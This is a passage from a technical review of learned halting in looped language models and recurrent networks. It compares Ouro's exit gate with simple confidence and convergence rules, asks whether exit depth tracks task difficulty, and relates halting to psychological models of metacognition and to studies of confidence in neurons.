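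In a further experiment, Popescu and colleagues froze trained models and fitted new gates to their hidden states, so the new gates could choose among the models' answers but not change them. On a model trained with fixed geometric weights, the new gates nearly matched the last loop's accuracy at a much lower average depth, though the simple rules remained competitive with them. On a model trained jointly with a gate, new gates did no better than the original one. Since the same kind of gate succeeded on the first model's states, it is unlikely that the gates failed on the second simply because they were too weak.

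The experiment also compared targets for training a gate on a frozen model. PonderNet's expected error worked better than the improvement from the next loop, a target modelled on the second stage of Ouro's training. Gates trained on next-loop improvement tended to exit later without gaining accuracy. In Ouro itself, the second stage improved the gate, so the ranking may not carry over to language.

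All this comes from tiny models, although Popescu and colleagues also found that simple rules work well on parity with strings of up to 40 bits. PonderNet's success on parity shows that joint training can work. The results from Popescu and colleagues support training the model with fixed weights first, then fitting a gate if a simple rule is not good enough. Ouro's developers followed only the second half of this order. They trained the model and gate together, then froze the model and retrained the gate.

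### Twelve comparisons on Ouro

Popescu and colleagues then tested two sizes of the released Ouro models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark, they compared the gate with the simple rule that had done best on separate validation questions.

The results split almost evenly between the simple rule and the gate. The simple rule was more accurate and used fewer loops in three cases. The gate did better on both measures in two cases, and in a third it matched the simple rule's accuracy with fewer loops. In the other six, one method was more accurate and the other used fewer loops.

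| Model and benchmark | Gate | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, HellaSwag | 72.8% at 3.94 loops | 72.9% at 3.13 loops |
| Ouro-1.4B, ARC-Challenge | 59.8% at 2.65 loops | 59.5% at 3.12 loops |
| Ouro-2.6B, OpenBookQA | 43.4% at 3.78 loops | 41.6% at 2.63 loops |

Most of the accuracy differences are less than a point and come from a single run. The simple rules also had an advantage because a different one could be selected for each benchmark, while there was only one gate. In eight of the twelve cases, the selected rule measured convergence of the hidden state, the kind of rule that had done badly on modular arithmetic. An engineer with no validation questions would not know which rule to use, so the gate would be a reasonable default.

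*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026), a later study of models that call external software tools, reports that stopping adaptively with Ouro's gate balances accuracy and computation better than using a fixed depth. That baseline is easier to beat than a confidence or convergence rule.

### A ranking that depends on the choice of threshold

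Varying a stopping rule's threshold produces a curve of results, from strict thresholds that save little computation to loose ones that reduce accuracy. A table like the one above shows only one point on each curve. Pagadala asked whether the method for choosing that point determines which rule performs best.

He used Ouro-1.4B with its weights frozen, preregistered the main analysis and opened a sealed test set of 8,517 questions only once. The main comparison covered 4,750 of them, from OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, with one stopping decision per question. He compared Ouro's gate with the small probe he had trained to predict whether the answer would change again. The probe's inputs include the top probability, two entropies and the gate's own cumulative exit probability.

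Pagadala used development questions to choose the thresholds in two ways. The lenient method picked the threshold that saved the most while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. The strict method also required an upper confidence bound on the loss to stay within one point. This bound was the 95th percentile of the losses across 2,000 resamples of the questions. The table gives savings as shares of the four-loop budget, averaged over the three benchmarks.

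| Stopping rule | Saving, lenient method | Saving, strict method |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 33.7% | 23.9% |
| Ouro's gate | 35.9% | 18.6% |
| KL between loops | – | 23.8% |
| Entropy | – | 17.9% |
| Top probability | – | 17.1% |
| Fixed depth | – | 8.3% |

The gate saved 2.2 points more than the probe under the lenient method (95% interval 1.8 to 2.6), but 5.3 points less under the strict method (4.9 to 5.7). The lenient result is weak evidence for the gate, because five of the six lenient thresholds lost more than one point on the test set. On OpenBookQA, the gate's lenient threshold was a cumulative exit probability of about 0.00002, which filters out almost nothing.

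The strict method penalises a rule for changing answers in both directions, even when the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the lenient method does not. Suppose two rules each lose a net five answers on 1,000 questions, or half a point. The first turns five right answers wrong, while the second turns 55 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right. The upper bound on the loss is about 0.9 points for the first rule and 2.2 for the second, so only the first passes. In an exploratory analysis on development data, Pagadala compared the probe and the gate at an equal saving of 20%. The probe changed the correctness of 1.3 answers per hundred, and the gate changed 3.3. But the KL rule changed even more answers than the gate and did as well as the probe on the test set, so the number of changed answers cannot be the whole explanation.

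The near-tie between the probe and the KL rule is more relevant to what training adds. The probe led by 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.7. Pagadala rightly says that this does not prove the two equal, but a trained probe with nine inputs showed no clear advantage over a single comparison of successive predictions. The KL rule also saved far more than the 16.2% saved by a rule based on the raw change in the answers' scores. Luo and Yu's analysis may explain part of this gap, because raising every score by the same amount changes the raw scores but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the KL divergence, unaffected.

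The probe's accuracy on Social IQa fell 3.26 points, from 43.3% to 40.1%, because it stopped too early on almost every question. It ended 1,785 of the 1,930 questions at the second loop. Ouro's gate lost no accuracy there, but it saved only 2.8% of the loops. The gate may keep its accuracy on unfamiliar questions more because it tends to stop late in general than because it detects that they are unfamiliar.

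Pagadala's paper is a single-author preprint about one model with four loops. He calculated the savings from complete runs rather than measuring the time saved by stopping early. The gate's developers trained it to make a decision for every token, but he used it to make one per question. The reversal is a good reason to distrust any claim that one stopping signal is simply better than another, including claims for the probe.

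### Early answers and late gates

If most predictions are final after one or two loops, a gate that halts late wastes computation. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues measured when predictions settle in eight looped models from four families (*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, 2026). They count a token as decided from the first loop after which the model's top choice never changes.

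Six of the eight models decided 76% to 89% of their generated tokens at the first loop. LoopUS, a looped version of an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model, decided 33% at the first loop and 96% by the second. Only Huginn decided gradually. It also decided 33% at the first loop, but took eight to eleven of its 16 loops to reach 90%.

The gates reacted much later. Olszowiec and colleagues say that a gate fires at the loop from which its output stays above 0.5.

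| Model | Loops run | Average loop of decision | Average loop at which gate fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 1.79 | 5.86 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 1.44 | 4.78 |
| LoopUS | 20 | 2.05 | 18.66 |

The measurement exaggerates this gap for Ouro. Ouro's own rule uses the cumulative exit probability, which under the uniform prior reaches 0.5 at the second loop, but none of the gate's first three outputs exceeds 0.5. Olszowiec and colleagues also ran Ouro for six loops, although its developers had trained it for only four. In the first stage of that training, the gate's output at the fourth loop has no effect. The average firing loops of 4.78 and 5.86 are therefore in a range where the gate had little or no training.

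Continuing after the top choice is fixed can also make sense given how the gate is trained. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, between 73% and 88% of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after that point. If the probability of the right token rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the top choice stays the same but the loss falls by log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41. Ouro's second training stage counts that as a large improvement and trains the gate to continue.

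It is also unclear how many of the later loops can safely be skipped. Olszowiec and colleagues ran every loop and examined the intermediate predictions afterwards, and they note that skipping loops might leave early tokens with less refined states and so harm later tokens. Pagadala cites a test, posted as a GitHub issue and not peer reviewed, in which Ouro ran about 55% of the loops on GSM8K under one gate setting and lost 7.35 points of accuracy.

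### Settled answers that are wrong

A prediction can stop changing and still be wrong. For 128 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Luo and Yu compared Huginn's answers at several loops with its answers at loop 32.

| Loop | Right both times | Wrong, later right | Right, later wrong | Same wrong answer | Different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 24 | 7 | 47 | 30 |
| 16 | 40 | 4 | 6 | 68 | 10 |
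| 31 | 44 | 0 | 1 | 80 | 3 |

At loop 16, 108 of the 128 answers were already the same as they would be at the end, and 68 of those 108 were wrong. The second half of the computation corrected four wrong answers and changed six correct answers to wrong ones.

In these counts, 40 of the 46 answers that were right at loop 16 matched the final ones (87%), as did 68 of the 82 wrong answers (83%). So even if a halting unit predicted perfectly which answers matched, using its predictions as confidence scores would give an AUROC of 0.52 for correctness, barely better than chance. At loop 4 the AUROC would be 0.64, because many wrong answers had yet to change.

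Huginn was weak in this test, with a final accuracy of 34% on questions where guessing gives 25%. A stronger model would settle on fewer wrong answers, so settling would more often coincide with a correct answer. That association would come from the model's accuracy and the mix of questions, not from the unit.

Some models fairly often replace a right answer with a wrong one as they run more loops. Olszowiec and colleagues checked this on prompt tokens, where the true next token is known, by comparing the prediction after the first loop with the one after the last.

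| Model | Wrong at first, right at the end | Right at first, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 19.1% | 2.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 3.9% | 6.3% |

In the two Thinking models, which have extra training on written reasoning, extra loops turned more correct predictions wrong than wrong ones correct. On most datasets, their predictions were best at the first or second loop. The two loops beyond Ouro's training depth may have contributed to this, and predicting the text of a prompt is a different task from answering it. Still, the finding shows that extra loops can do harm, so a gate that halts late can't be defended by assuming they are harmless.

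For 3% to 11% of prompt tokens across the eight models, an earlier loop predicted the right token but the last loop did not. A majority vote over the loops never beat the best single loop. Using the correct earlier predictions would have required a way to tell which loop to trust, and counting how many loops gave each answer did not provide one.

### What a gate would have to add to output confidence

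In these experiments, Ouro's gate performs about as well as simple statistics of the model's predictions and states. This is unsurprising, because the gate and the output layer read the same hidden state. The gate's value may be a rough summary of how peaked or settled the prediction is, which would explain the gate without assuming that the model separately estimates its own reliability.

Two rules can save the same number of loops by stopping on different questions, so equal savings do not prove that the gate contains no extra information. The most direct evidence comes from Pagadala's exploratory work. On development data, his probe saved 5.3 points more than the gate alone, but only 2.1 points more when the gate's value was removed from its inputs. The gate therefore seems to have added information beyond the top probability and the entropies. However, he gives no interval for the difference.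 An untrained KL rule also later matched the full probe, so comparing successive predictions may supply the same information.

The probe's target was stability. A similar test for self-assessment would predict whether each answer is right from output confidence alone, then add the gate's value and check whether the predictions improve on new questions. If they do not, any ability to recognise errors lies in the output probabilities, and the gate is at most another way of reading it. The network may still assess its answers, but the halting unit would not be evidence that it does.

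Inputs where simple rules go wrong, such as the random ID digit and bit-by-bit parity, would be the most informative. The 0.9 rule continues on both and a KL rule stops on both, but continuing helps only on the parity problem. A gate that stopped on the digit and continued on the parity problem would be using information about the unfinished computation that the output's confidence and convergence don't provide.

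## Whether the number of steps tracks difficulty

If a halting unit responds to unfinished computation, the network should run longer on inputs that need more computation. So far, difficulty has meant the number of steps a network needs to reach its best answer. Experimenters usually vary the size of the task instead, such as the number of bits in a string or digits in a sum, because it is easier to control. Psychologists often judge difficulty by how long people take to respond. These measures tend to rise together, but they can differ a great deal. Computing the parity of the same 40 bits can take one network three steps and another forty, and might take a person half a minute.

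### Bits, digits and logic gates

Graves plotted the number of steps against task size for his artificial tasks. On parity, the number of steps in the more successful networks grew roughly in line with the number of bits, and it generally grew faster when the time penalty was lower. Some networks with the lowest penalties ran much longer once the string exceeded about 32 bits, which Graves took as a sign of an inefficient algorithm. With high penalties, the error rate rose sharply with length but the number of steps hardly changed, so it could not be used to tell hard strings from easy ones.

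In the addition task, the network reads several numbers in turn and gives the running total after each. In the most efficient networks, each extra digit added about one step, as in the long addition taught at school. Another network, trained with a weaker penalty, took at least about one step for each digit of both numbers being added, or roughly ten steps for two five-digit numbers. In both cases the number of steps grew with the size of the task, but the rate depended on the network.

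In the logic task, each input contains a pair of bits and a chain of one to ten logic gates, simple operations such as AND that turn two bits into one. Some networks took more than ten steps on a single gate, even though that should be the easiest case. From five gates to ten, the number of steps rose gradually, as expected. Networks without learned halting began to fail abruptly after five gates, so Graves suggests that a network can learn up to about five gates as a single combined operation but has to work through longer chains piece by piece.

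That would explain a change of behaviour at five gates, but not ten steps on one gate. A weak penalty may partly explain the extra steps. At 0.0001, the lowest penalty Graves tried, ten unnecessary steps add only 0.001 to the loss, so the penalty does little to discourage them. Whatever the cause, the exit depths of these networks do not even rank the inputs by number of gates.

On the sorting task, the network receives numbers one at a time and then has to give their order. The number of steps it took rose sharply near the end of the list, and rose much higher for longer lists than for a list of five. Most of the comparisons become possible only once the network has nearly all the numbers, so the extra steps seem to have gone where there was most work to do, even though the last number is no harder to read than the first.

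PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate on parity strings longer than any it had trained on, which suggests that its extra steps there helped. Adaptive Computation Time performed at chance on the same strings. But the increase from about three PonderNet steps to about five is a difference between separate networks, because Banino and colleagues trained and tested the networks that took about three steps separately, on strings of 1 to 64 bits. In the test on longer strings, the average string was about 2.2 times as long, and the networks took about 1.7 times as many steps. This fits the idea that steps grow with length, but a plot of one network's steps against length, like those Graves made, would be better evidence.

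### Full stops and random digits

Graves trained networks to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. The networks consistently took extra steps at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. They also took extra steps at the opening brackets of markup tags, but not on the random ID numbers described earlier.

| Character just read | Uncertainty about the next character | Extra steps |
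|---|---|---|
| Space | High | Some |
| Comma or full stop | Low | More |
| Digit of a random ID | High | None |

The number of steps does not consistently track the network's uncertainty. It does at spaces, where the network takes extra steps and a new word can start with almost any letter. But the network takes the most steps at commas and full stops, where it can be almost certain of the next character because a space nearly always follows. It takes no extra steps on the random ID digits, although it is highly uncertain there.

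Graves speculates that the network uses the extra steps to prepare predictions about the next word or clause, and compares this with the pauses psychologists have found when people read at their own pace. Training could produce this behavior because the gradient includes a term for the state carried forward to later characters. After a full stop, a better state can improve predictions throughout the next sentence, even though the next character is already certain. After a random digit, more computation doesn't improve the next prediction and usually doesn't improve later ones. The pattern therefore fits how much another step would help, provided that this includes improvements to predictions several characters later.

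This evidence comes from plots of one network, and since halting hardly improved the predictions, it is unclear how much the pauses helped. The pauses could also arise because the halting unit learned a typical number of steps for each character, without using any information about how the computation was going. One could test this by comparing full stops that end sentences with those inside numbers such as 3.14. If the network paused equally at both, it would be reacting to the character itself, and the pauses would no longer suggest that it monitors its own progress, though exit depth would still differ from uncertainty.

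### Tasks with a known amount of work

Nobody knows how much computation a token of ordinary text requires, so it is hard to check whether a model gives more to harder tokens. In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) therefore used artificial tasks of adjustable size. They built two versions of a small looped transformer, ANIRA, with 5 to 14 million parameters. ANIRA-E sets each token's exit depth before the loops begin, using only the output of the first layers. ANIRA-O applies a halting unit to the state after every loop, as PonderNet does. Training uses no difficulty labels, but rewards both versions for accurate answers and penalises them for departing from a prior that usually favours shallow exits.

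The models learned to use more loops on bigger problems anyway. In one task they evaluated arithmetic expressions with 3 to 16 operations. In another they listed everything that a chosen node depends on in a network of 3 to 30 nodes. Accuracy was 94.3% on the arithmetic and 100% on the dependencies, and the average number of loops on answer tokens rose with problem size in both. Moosa and colleagues also trained models on sentences from an artificial grammar and ran a conventional parser over the text. Tokens tended to get more loops when the parser had more possible readings to consider, with a correlation of 0.67 for ANIRA-E and 0.46 for ANIRA-O.

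A further experiment covered 23 standard algorithmic problems, such as sorting, with training examples at only some input sizes. The number of loops still generally increased with size, but accuracy dropped sharply at sizes missing from training, even those between two trained sizes. The models had apparently learned separate solutions for particular sizes. Their exit depths looked reasonable even where their answers were wrong, so exit depth is not a reliable sign of correctness, and a rise in steps with task size is poor evidence that the steps accomplish anything.

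The two versions used different information to set their depth. For the dependency task, Moosa and colleagues used a regression to predict the number of loops on each answer token from features of the corresponding node. The regression had a separate baseline for each network size, so size alone cannot explain the results. Each coefficient is the change in loops for a one-unit increase in that feature.

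| Feature | ANIRA-E | ANIRA-O |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that directly depend on this one | +0.134 | +0.168 |
| Depth reached in the search | −0.005 | +0.302 |
| Nodes still waiting in the search | +0.047 | +0.171 |
| Nodes that this answer makes available | −0.079 | −0.286 |

ANIRA-O runs about 1.2 extra loops for a node four levels deeper in the search, while ANIRA-E runs practically none. ANIRA-E's loop count depends mainly on how many connections a node has, which is part of the problem as given. ANIRA-O's depends on both the number of connections and how far the search has progressed. This suggests that a halting unit can learn to use information about the computation when it has access to the intermediate states.

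But early decisions do not always depend on such superficial cues. The arithmetic task puts each operator before its operands, so 3 + 4 becomes + 3 4. When ANIRA-E read an operator just after completing a subexpression, it used more loops the larger that subexpression was. The formula that Moosa and colleagues fitted gives about 7.1 loops after a subexpression of four operations at a nesting depth of two, compared with 1.5 to 2.7 for a number token. The model seems to have started solving the problem while still reading it. It could set the number of loops in advance because the text so far already showed how much of the calculation it could do.

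### Length and the number of loops

In most of these tasks, longer problems need more work, and the network can detect the length from the input. A halting unit could therefore learn to run in proportion to the length without measuring progress, and the number of steps would still rise with difficulty.

Kuo, Chayti and colleagues studied how a related confound affects training in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026). They trained looped transformers on binary addition with fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60. A common training scheme sets the number of loops equal to the number of digits. A network trained this way is never trained on long inputs with few loops or short inputs with many, so it can come to depend on the match between the two. Kuo and colleagues compared this scheme with three others over 32 training runs each.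 The "best loop" column counts an answer as right if any loop, up to two more than the number of digits, gave the correct sum.

| Loops in training | Accuracy at the best loop | Accuracy with the method's own stopping rule | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 |
| Equal to the number of digits | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 |
| Number of digits, plus or minus up to 5 at random | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 |
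| Learned halting | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 |

(The spread is the standard deviation of best-loop accuracy, in percentage points.)

Adding randomness to the number of loops made the runs more consistent and raised accuracy. Kuo and colleagues attribute the original instability to the correlation between input length and loop count, but this can't be the only cause. Using 20 loops for every input removes that correlation, yet the runs still differed considerably, with a spread of 23.8 points on a bracket-matching task. In a test on addition, Kuo and colleagues averaged the training error over neighbouring loops instead of picking one at random, and the spread fell to 3.9 points. The stability seems to come from training at several depths, with or without randomness.

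Their learned method rewards a halting unit for stopping where the error is low. It does not penalise the number of loops, and adds only a small bonus for keeping the choice of depth varied. The unit still shifted its stopping probabilities towards later loops as the number of digits grew, so exit depth can follow input length without a penalty on loops. On a copying task, the same method gave consistent runs, but its best-loop accuracy was 43.2%, compared with 68.7% when the number of loops equalled the input length. A network can therefore learn a regular stopping pattern even when its computation does not extend to longer inputs.

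Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026) report more successful extrapolation in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*. They trained one-layer looped transformers with PonderNet's halting on decimal addition. They gave the models no information about digit positions, but wrote the digits in reverse so that the model produces its answer in the order in which carries move. A model trained on numbers of up to 10 digits stayed above 99% accuracy up to 13 digits. Training on up to 20 digits extended this to 34, and training on up to 40 extended it to 72. The number of loops kept rising with the length of the answer beyond the training range.

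To test whether halting mattered, Ibrahimli and colleagues trained a version that always ran 40 loops. It learned sums of up to 20 digits but did much worse on 21 to 30. This was a single run, which is a serious limitation because such runs varied a lot in Kuo and colleagues' experiments. Fixing the number of loops also removed PonderNet's training objective, which scores the answer at every loop. Training at several depths improved results by itself in Kuo and colleagues' experiments, so the comparison does not show that stopping at the right time caused the extrapolation. PonderNet's method also does not guarantee success. When Kuo and colleagues tried a version of it on their binary sums, it reached only 29.4% at the best loop, with a spread of 15.1 points.

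In the stronger part of the addition study, Ibrahimli and colleagues decoded the model's answer at every loop and found that later digits of the sum became readable at later loops. For each digit, the halting probability rose after the correct digit had become readable. The halting unit was therefore tracking the progress of the computation, or at least something correlated with it, such as the digit's position.

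The task does not require the model to work in this order. Each digit of a sum depends only on the two digits above it and the incoming carry. With random digits, the neighbouring pair determines that carry nine times out of ten, because only a pair adding up to exactly 9 depends on what came before. A transformer has access to the whole problem at once, so it could in principle compute most digits in a few loops. This model's exit depth grew because it instead worked through the digits in sequence.

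### Curves and mazes

With images, researchers can vary the amount of work a task requires without changing the size of the input. In the PathFinder task, an image contains two long dashed curves, some shorter distractors and two dots, and the network must judge whether both dots lie on the same curve. Every image is 160 by 160 pixels, but the number of dashes per curve varies. Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, added Adaptive Computation Time to recurrent image networks and trained them on curves of 9, 14 and 18 dashes.

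The networks typically stopped after four to six steps on the shortest curves and took up to nine on curves of 24 dashes, which were longer than any in training. The best network, LocRNN, scored 92.9% on curves of 21 dashes and 85.8% on curves of 24, where guessing gives 50%. Its answers were therefore still mostly right when the networks took extra steps, unlike ANIRA's when it ran extra loops at unfamiliar sizes. However, longer curves put more dashes on the screen, so a cue in the image could still have influenced the halting unit.

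On mazes, the number of steps correlated strongly with the length of the correct route. Bigger mazes usually have longer routes, so a correlation among mazes of one size would be more convincing. After training on 9-by-9 and 15-by-15 mazes, LocRNN solved 86.8% of 19-by-19 mazes but only about half of 25-by-25 mazes.

Veerabadran and colleagues also tried a convergence rule on another recurrent network, stopping when the change in its hidden state fell below a tenth of the first change. With this rule, the network performed at chance on the longer PathFinder curves and solved 50.3% of 19-by-19 mazes. That was well above the 16.2% it solved with the number of steps used in training, but below LocRNN's score. The gap with LocRNN is not all due to the stopping rule, because the networks also differ. But convergence rules have the same weakness on mazes as on bit-by-bit parity. In the first few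 steps, a network may mark no part of the maze as belonging to the route, so its output stays the same because it has not yet found anything.

### Human response times

Route length and the number of dashes measure the task and may not match how difficult people find it. A person may take longer to solve a short maze with many dead ends than to follow a long corridor. Showing that exit depth matches human difficulty would require comparing it with human response times.

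*CogPonder* (Ansarinia and Cardoso-Leite, 2023) made such a comparison on two standard psychological tests. In the Stroop test, people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour, and they are slower when the two conflict. In the 2-back test, they report whether a letter matches the one shown two places earlier. CogPonder surrounds a simple response network with a controller that halts much as PonderNet does. After training on data from 521 participants, it approximately reproduced their average accuracy and response times in both tests, as well as the spread of response times.

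This agreement comes from the training. PonderNet penalises divergence from a geometric prior over steps, while CogPonder penalises divergence from human response times, counting each step as 20 milliseconds. If a person took 600 milliseconds and the model set aside 200 for seeing the stimulus and pressing the key, training would pull the controller towards 20 steps, whether or not the network needed them. The method is reasonable for modelling human behaviour, which was Ansarinia and Cardoso-Leite's aim, but it does not show that the same things are difficult for networks and people. A better test would train the controller only to answer correctly, then check whether it takes more steps on the trials where people are slow.

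Ansarinia and Cardoso-Leite contrast their model with RTNet, an earlier network whose response times depend on its uncertainty about the decision. Slow human responses could reflect either uncertainty or the amount of computation, and fitting a network to those response times cannot determine which.

### The network's own difficulty

The evidence best supports the view that exit depth tracks difficulty for the network itself, rather than either of the other two kinds of difficulty. Exit depth can vary between networks, and during training, while the task stays the same. On the longest PathFinder curves, LocRNN mostly took nine steps, while a different recurrent network trained on the same images took no more than seven. Within a single training run, the number of loops the ANIRA models used rose towards the maximum as they learned to solve the problems. It then fell while accuracy held steady,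 because the models had found ways to solve problems of the same size in fewer loops.

In a test on written mathematics, the number of steps barely changed as the questions became harder by human standards. Moosa and colleagues added both kinds of exit decision to a looped version of a Llama language model and tested it on grade-school word problems. The harder sets add one or two clauses to each question. ANIRA-O's accuracy fell from 43.7% on the original questions to 5.1% on the hardest, while its average number of loops per answer token went from 4.11 to 4.00. ANIRA-E's accuracy fell from 45.7% to 5.8%, and its number of loops also hardly changed.

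Extra loops might not have helped with the hardest questions, so this result may not mean that the model failed to recognise them. A model that always ran eight loops also got only 5.8% of them right. Most of the hardest questions were beyond these models at any available depth, much like the random ID digits. The averages could also hide extra computation, because a model that writes a longer answer to a harder question does more computation in total without using more loops per token.

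Exit depth only approximately tracks even how difficult a problem is for the network itself. The penalty can make a network stop before it has finished or leave it running long after. A network that takes ten steps on one logic gate might need all ten because it learned an odd procedure, or it might have had the answer after the first. Graves's plots show only where the network stopped, so they cannot distinguish these cases. Forcing the network to exit at earlier steps would show whether it already had the answer.

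## Whether learned halting is metacognition

A halting unit might not count as metacognitive even if it perfectly tracked how much difficulty the network was having. *MIND over Body* (Mathur, Pearlmutter and Plis, 2025) credits a network that adapts its computation time with "self-introspection capabilities". Psychologists have studied monitoring and control in people for decades, and their models give a way to judge such claims.

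### The two levels of Nelson and Narens

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide cognition into an object level and a meta level. The object level does the work, such as learning a word or searching memory for a name. The meta level holds a model of the object level, but not vice versa. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level and updates that model. Control runs in the other direction and can start, continue or end an object-level process.

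Nelson and Narens's account of memory search closely resembles halting. Someone who can't immediately recall the capital of Finland keeps searching only while they still feel that they know it and are willing to spend the time. They report that people with a stronger feeling of knowing take longer to give up.

| Part of the model | In a halting network | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Object level | The repeated block | Yes |
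| Monitoring | The halting unit reads the hidden state after each step | Yes |
| Control | The halting signal ends the repetition | Yes, if the software uses the signal |
| Model of the object level | The unit's learned weights and, in some designs, a running total | Doubtful |

Whether a trained halting unit meets the condition on control can depend on the program that runs it. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that receives information about a system but can't affect it. The halting head of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model is nearly in that position at test time, because the released code almost never uses its output.

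The model of the object level is the part of Nelson and Narens's framework that learned halting matches least. They want this model to be dynamic, such as a mental simulation, whereas a typical halting unit computes one weighted sum. A running total of halting values changes during the computation, but it records only how close the network is to stopping. The hidden state could contain a richer model if the repeated block estimates its own progress and the halting unit only reads that estimate. But then the same block both performs the task and assesses progress, so the two levels are hard to separate.

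A badly calibrated halting unit could still be metacognitive on Nelson and Narens's account, which treats people as imperfect measuring devices of their own minds. In one experiment they describe, students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled only 49% of the items.

### Stopping when the evidence reaches a bound

A leading theory of simple perceptual decisions holds that the brain adds up noisy evidence for each possible answer and stops when one answer's total reaches a bound. The theory has no separate meta level.

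Suppose an observer has to judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, and each glance gives the correct direction 75% of the time. A glance that favours "right" multiplies the odds of "right" by 0.75/0.25, or 3, and a glance that favours "left" divides them by 3. If both directions were equally likely at the start and the observer stops once one direction leads by two glances, the odds in favour of that direction are 9 to 1, which means 90% accuracy. This stopping rule fixes the observer's confidence in advance, so the observer doesn't need to estimate it separately.

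In this example, a lead of two means 90% accuracy whether the observer reached it in two glances or ten. Accuracy would depend on the time taken if half the displays were pure noise, with no true drift, and the observer couldn't tell which ones.

| Glances before stopping | Accuracy if every display is informative | Accuracy if half are pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 72% |
| 10 | 90% | 61% |

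Informative displays usually give one option a lead sooner, so a fast decision is more likely to have come from an informative display. Elapsed time helps an observer judge accuracy only when difficulty varies and the observer has no better measure of difficulty.

Adaptive Computation Time also stops at a bound, but its running total doesn't measure evidence for any answer, so reaching 0.99 doesn't indicate how accurate the answer is. A closer equivalent is a calibrated correctness head with a threshold of 0.9, which stops only when the answer has at least a 90% chance of being right.

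### Neurons that signal both choice and certainty

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, looked for this mechanism in two monkeys. The monkeys watched moving dots for 100 to 900 milliseconds and, after a delay, looked towards one of two targets to report the dots' direction. A correct report earned a drink. On half the trials, a third target appeared during the delay, and choosing it earned a smaller but guaranteed drink. The monkeys could not know beforehand whether it would appear.

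The monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they declined it, they were more accurate than on trials where it was never available, even at the same strength and duration of motion. If they had only learned that weak motion was risky, their accuracy would not have differed in this way at a given level of difficulty. The pattern also held when Kiani and Shadlen replayed exactly the same dots, so the monkeys' choices depended partly on variation inside the brain.

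Kiani and Shadlen also recorded 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a region where activity builds up as a decision forms. The neurons fired strongly before a monkey chose one direction and weakly before it chose the other. On trials where the monkey later took the sure reward, they fired at an intermediate rate, even before that option appeared. Firing rates varied too little from trial to trial for this to be an average of strong and weak trials. Even when the dots were identical, chance fluctuations in firing helped predict whether the monkey would opt out.

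A simple model fitted this behaviour. It accumulates evidence, computes the log-odds of being right from the total and the elapsed time, and opts out when the log-odds are too low.

When observers choose when to stop, the winning total is always at the bound, so the theory can't use it to distinguish a sure decision from a doubtful one. In *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014) proposed that confidence then depends on how far behind the losing total is and how long the decision took. Six people reported the direction of motion and their confidence with a single eye movement. For motion of the same strength, they were less confident in slower decisions.

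Slower decisions usually rest on weaker evidence, so Kiani and colleagues tried to change only the decision time. On half of the trials with the weakest motion, they played the last few frames backwards for 160 milliseconds to cancel some of the evidence already accumulated. In five people, this lengthened decisions by an average of 223 milliseconds. It had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it lowered confidence by about as much as the extra time predicted. The cancellation was approximate, and a small loss of accuracy could have gone undetected. Still, in four of the five people, confidence fell further than their accuracy could explain.

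*A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) found that the neurons favouring the chosen option may carry more information than their combined activity suggests. Zylberberg and Shadlen reanalysed recordings from two monkeys and trained a decoder to use neural activity just before the eye movement to predict whether the choice was right. Average activity had reached its usual level by then, but the decoder still achieved an AUROC of 0.72. Some neurons varied with the strength of the motion and others with elapsed time, and averaging had hidden both. The monkeys gave no confidence reports, so nobody knows whether their brains use this information. In a halting network, the stopping signal could likewise look the same on every input while the hidden state still separates good answers from bad ones.

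### Judging difficulty from effort

In Nelson and Narens's account, monitoring informs control. Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006), in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, argue that control can also inform monitoring. When the material determines how much effort people spend, they can use that effort as a sign of difficulty, and more effort lowers their feeling of knowing. Koriat (2015), in *Knowing by Doing*, gives the example of study time, a good indicator of the effort on which people base their judgements of how well they have learned something. Koriat compares this with William James's view that we are afraid because we run away.

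This suggests a second way a network could assess itself, without estimating difficulty beforehand. Suppose a looped model stops by a simple convergence rule and takes three loops on one question and twelve on another. If a later process had access to the loop count, it could use it to judge the second question harder, even though the halting rule itself did not judge difficulty.

When people deliberately invest more effort, for instance because an item matters more to them, Koriat and colleagues predict the opposite pattern, in which the extra effort raises confidence. They found evidence of both patterns within the same situation.

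The dots example shows why both can be reasonable. When every display is informative, an observer who requires a lead of four glances instead of two takes 7.8 glances on average instead of 3.2, and accuracy rises from 90% to almost 99%. When the required lead stays at two and some displays are noise, longer decisions are less accurate. To interpret its own step count, a network would likewise need to distinguish steps the input required from steps added by a stricter threshold. For example, if an operator raises Ouro's exit threshold, every question looks harder when judged only by step count.

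### The value of a computation

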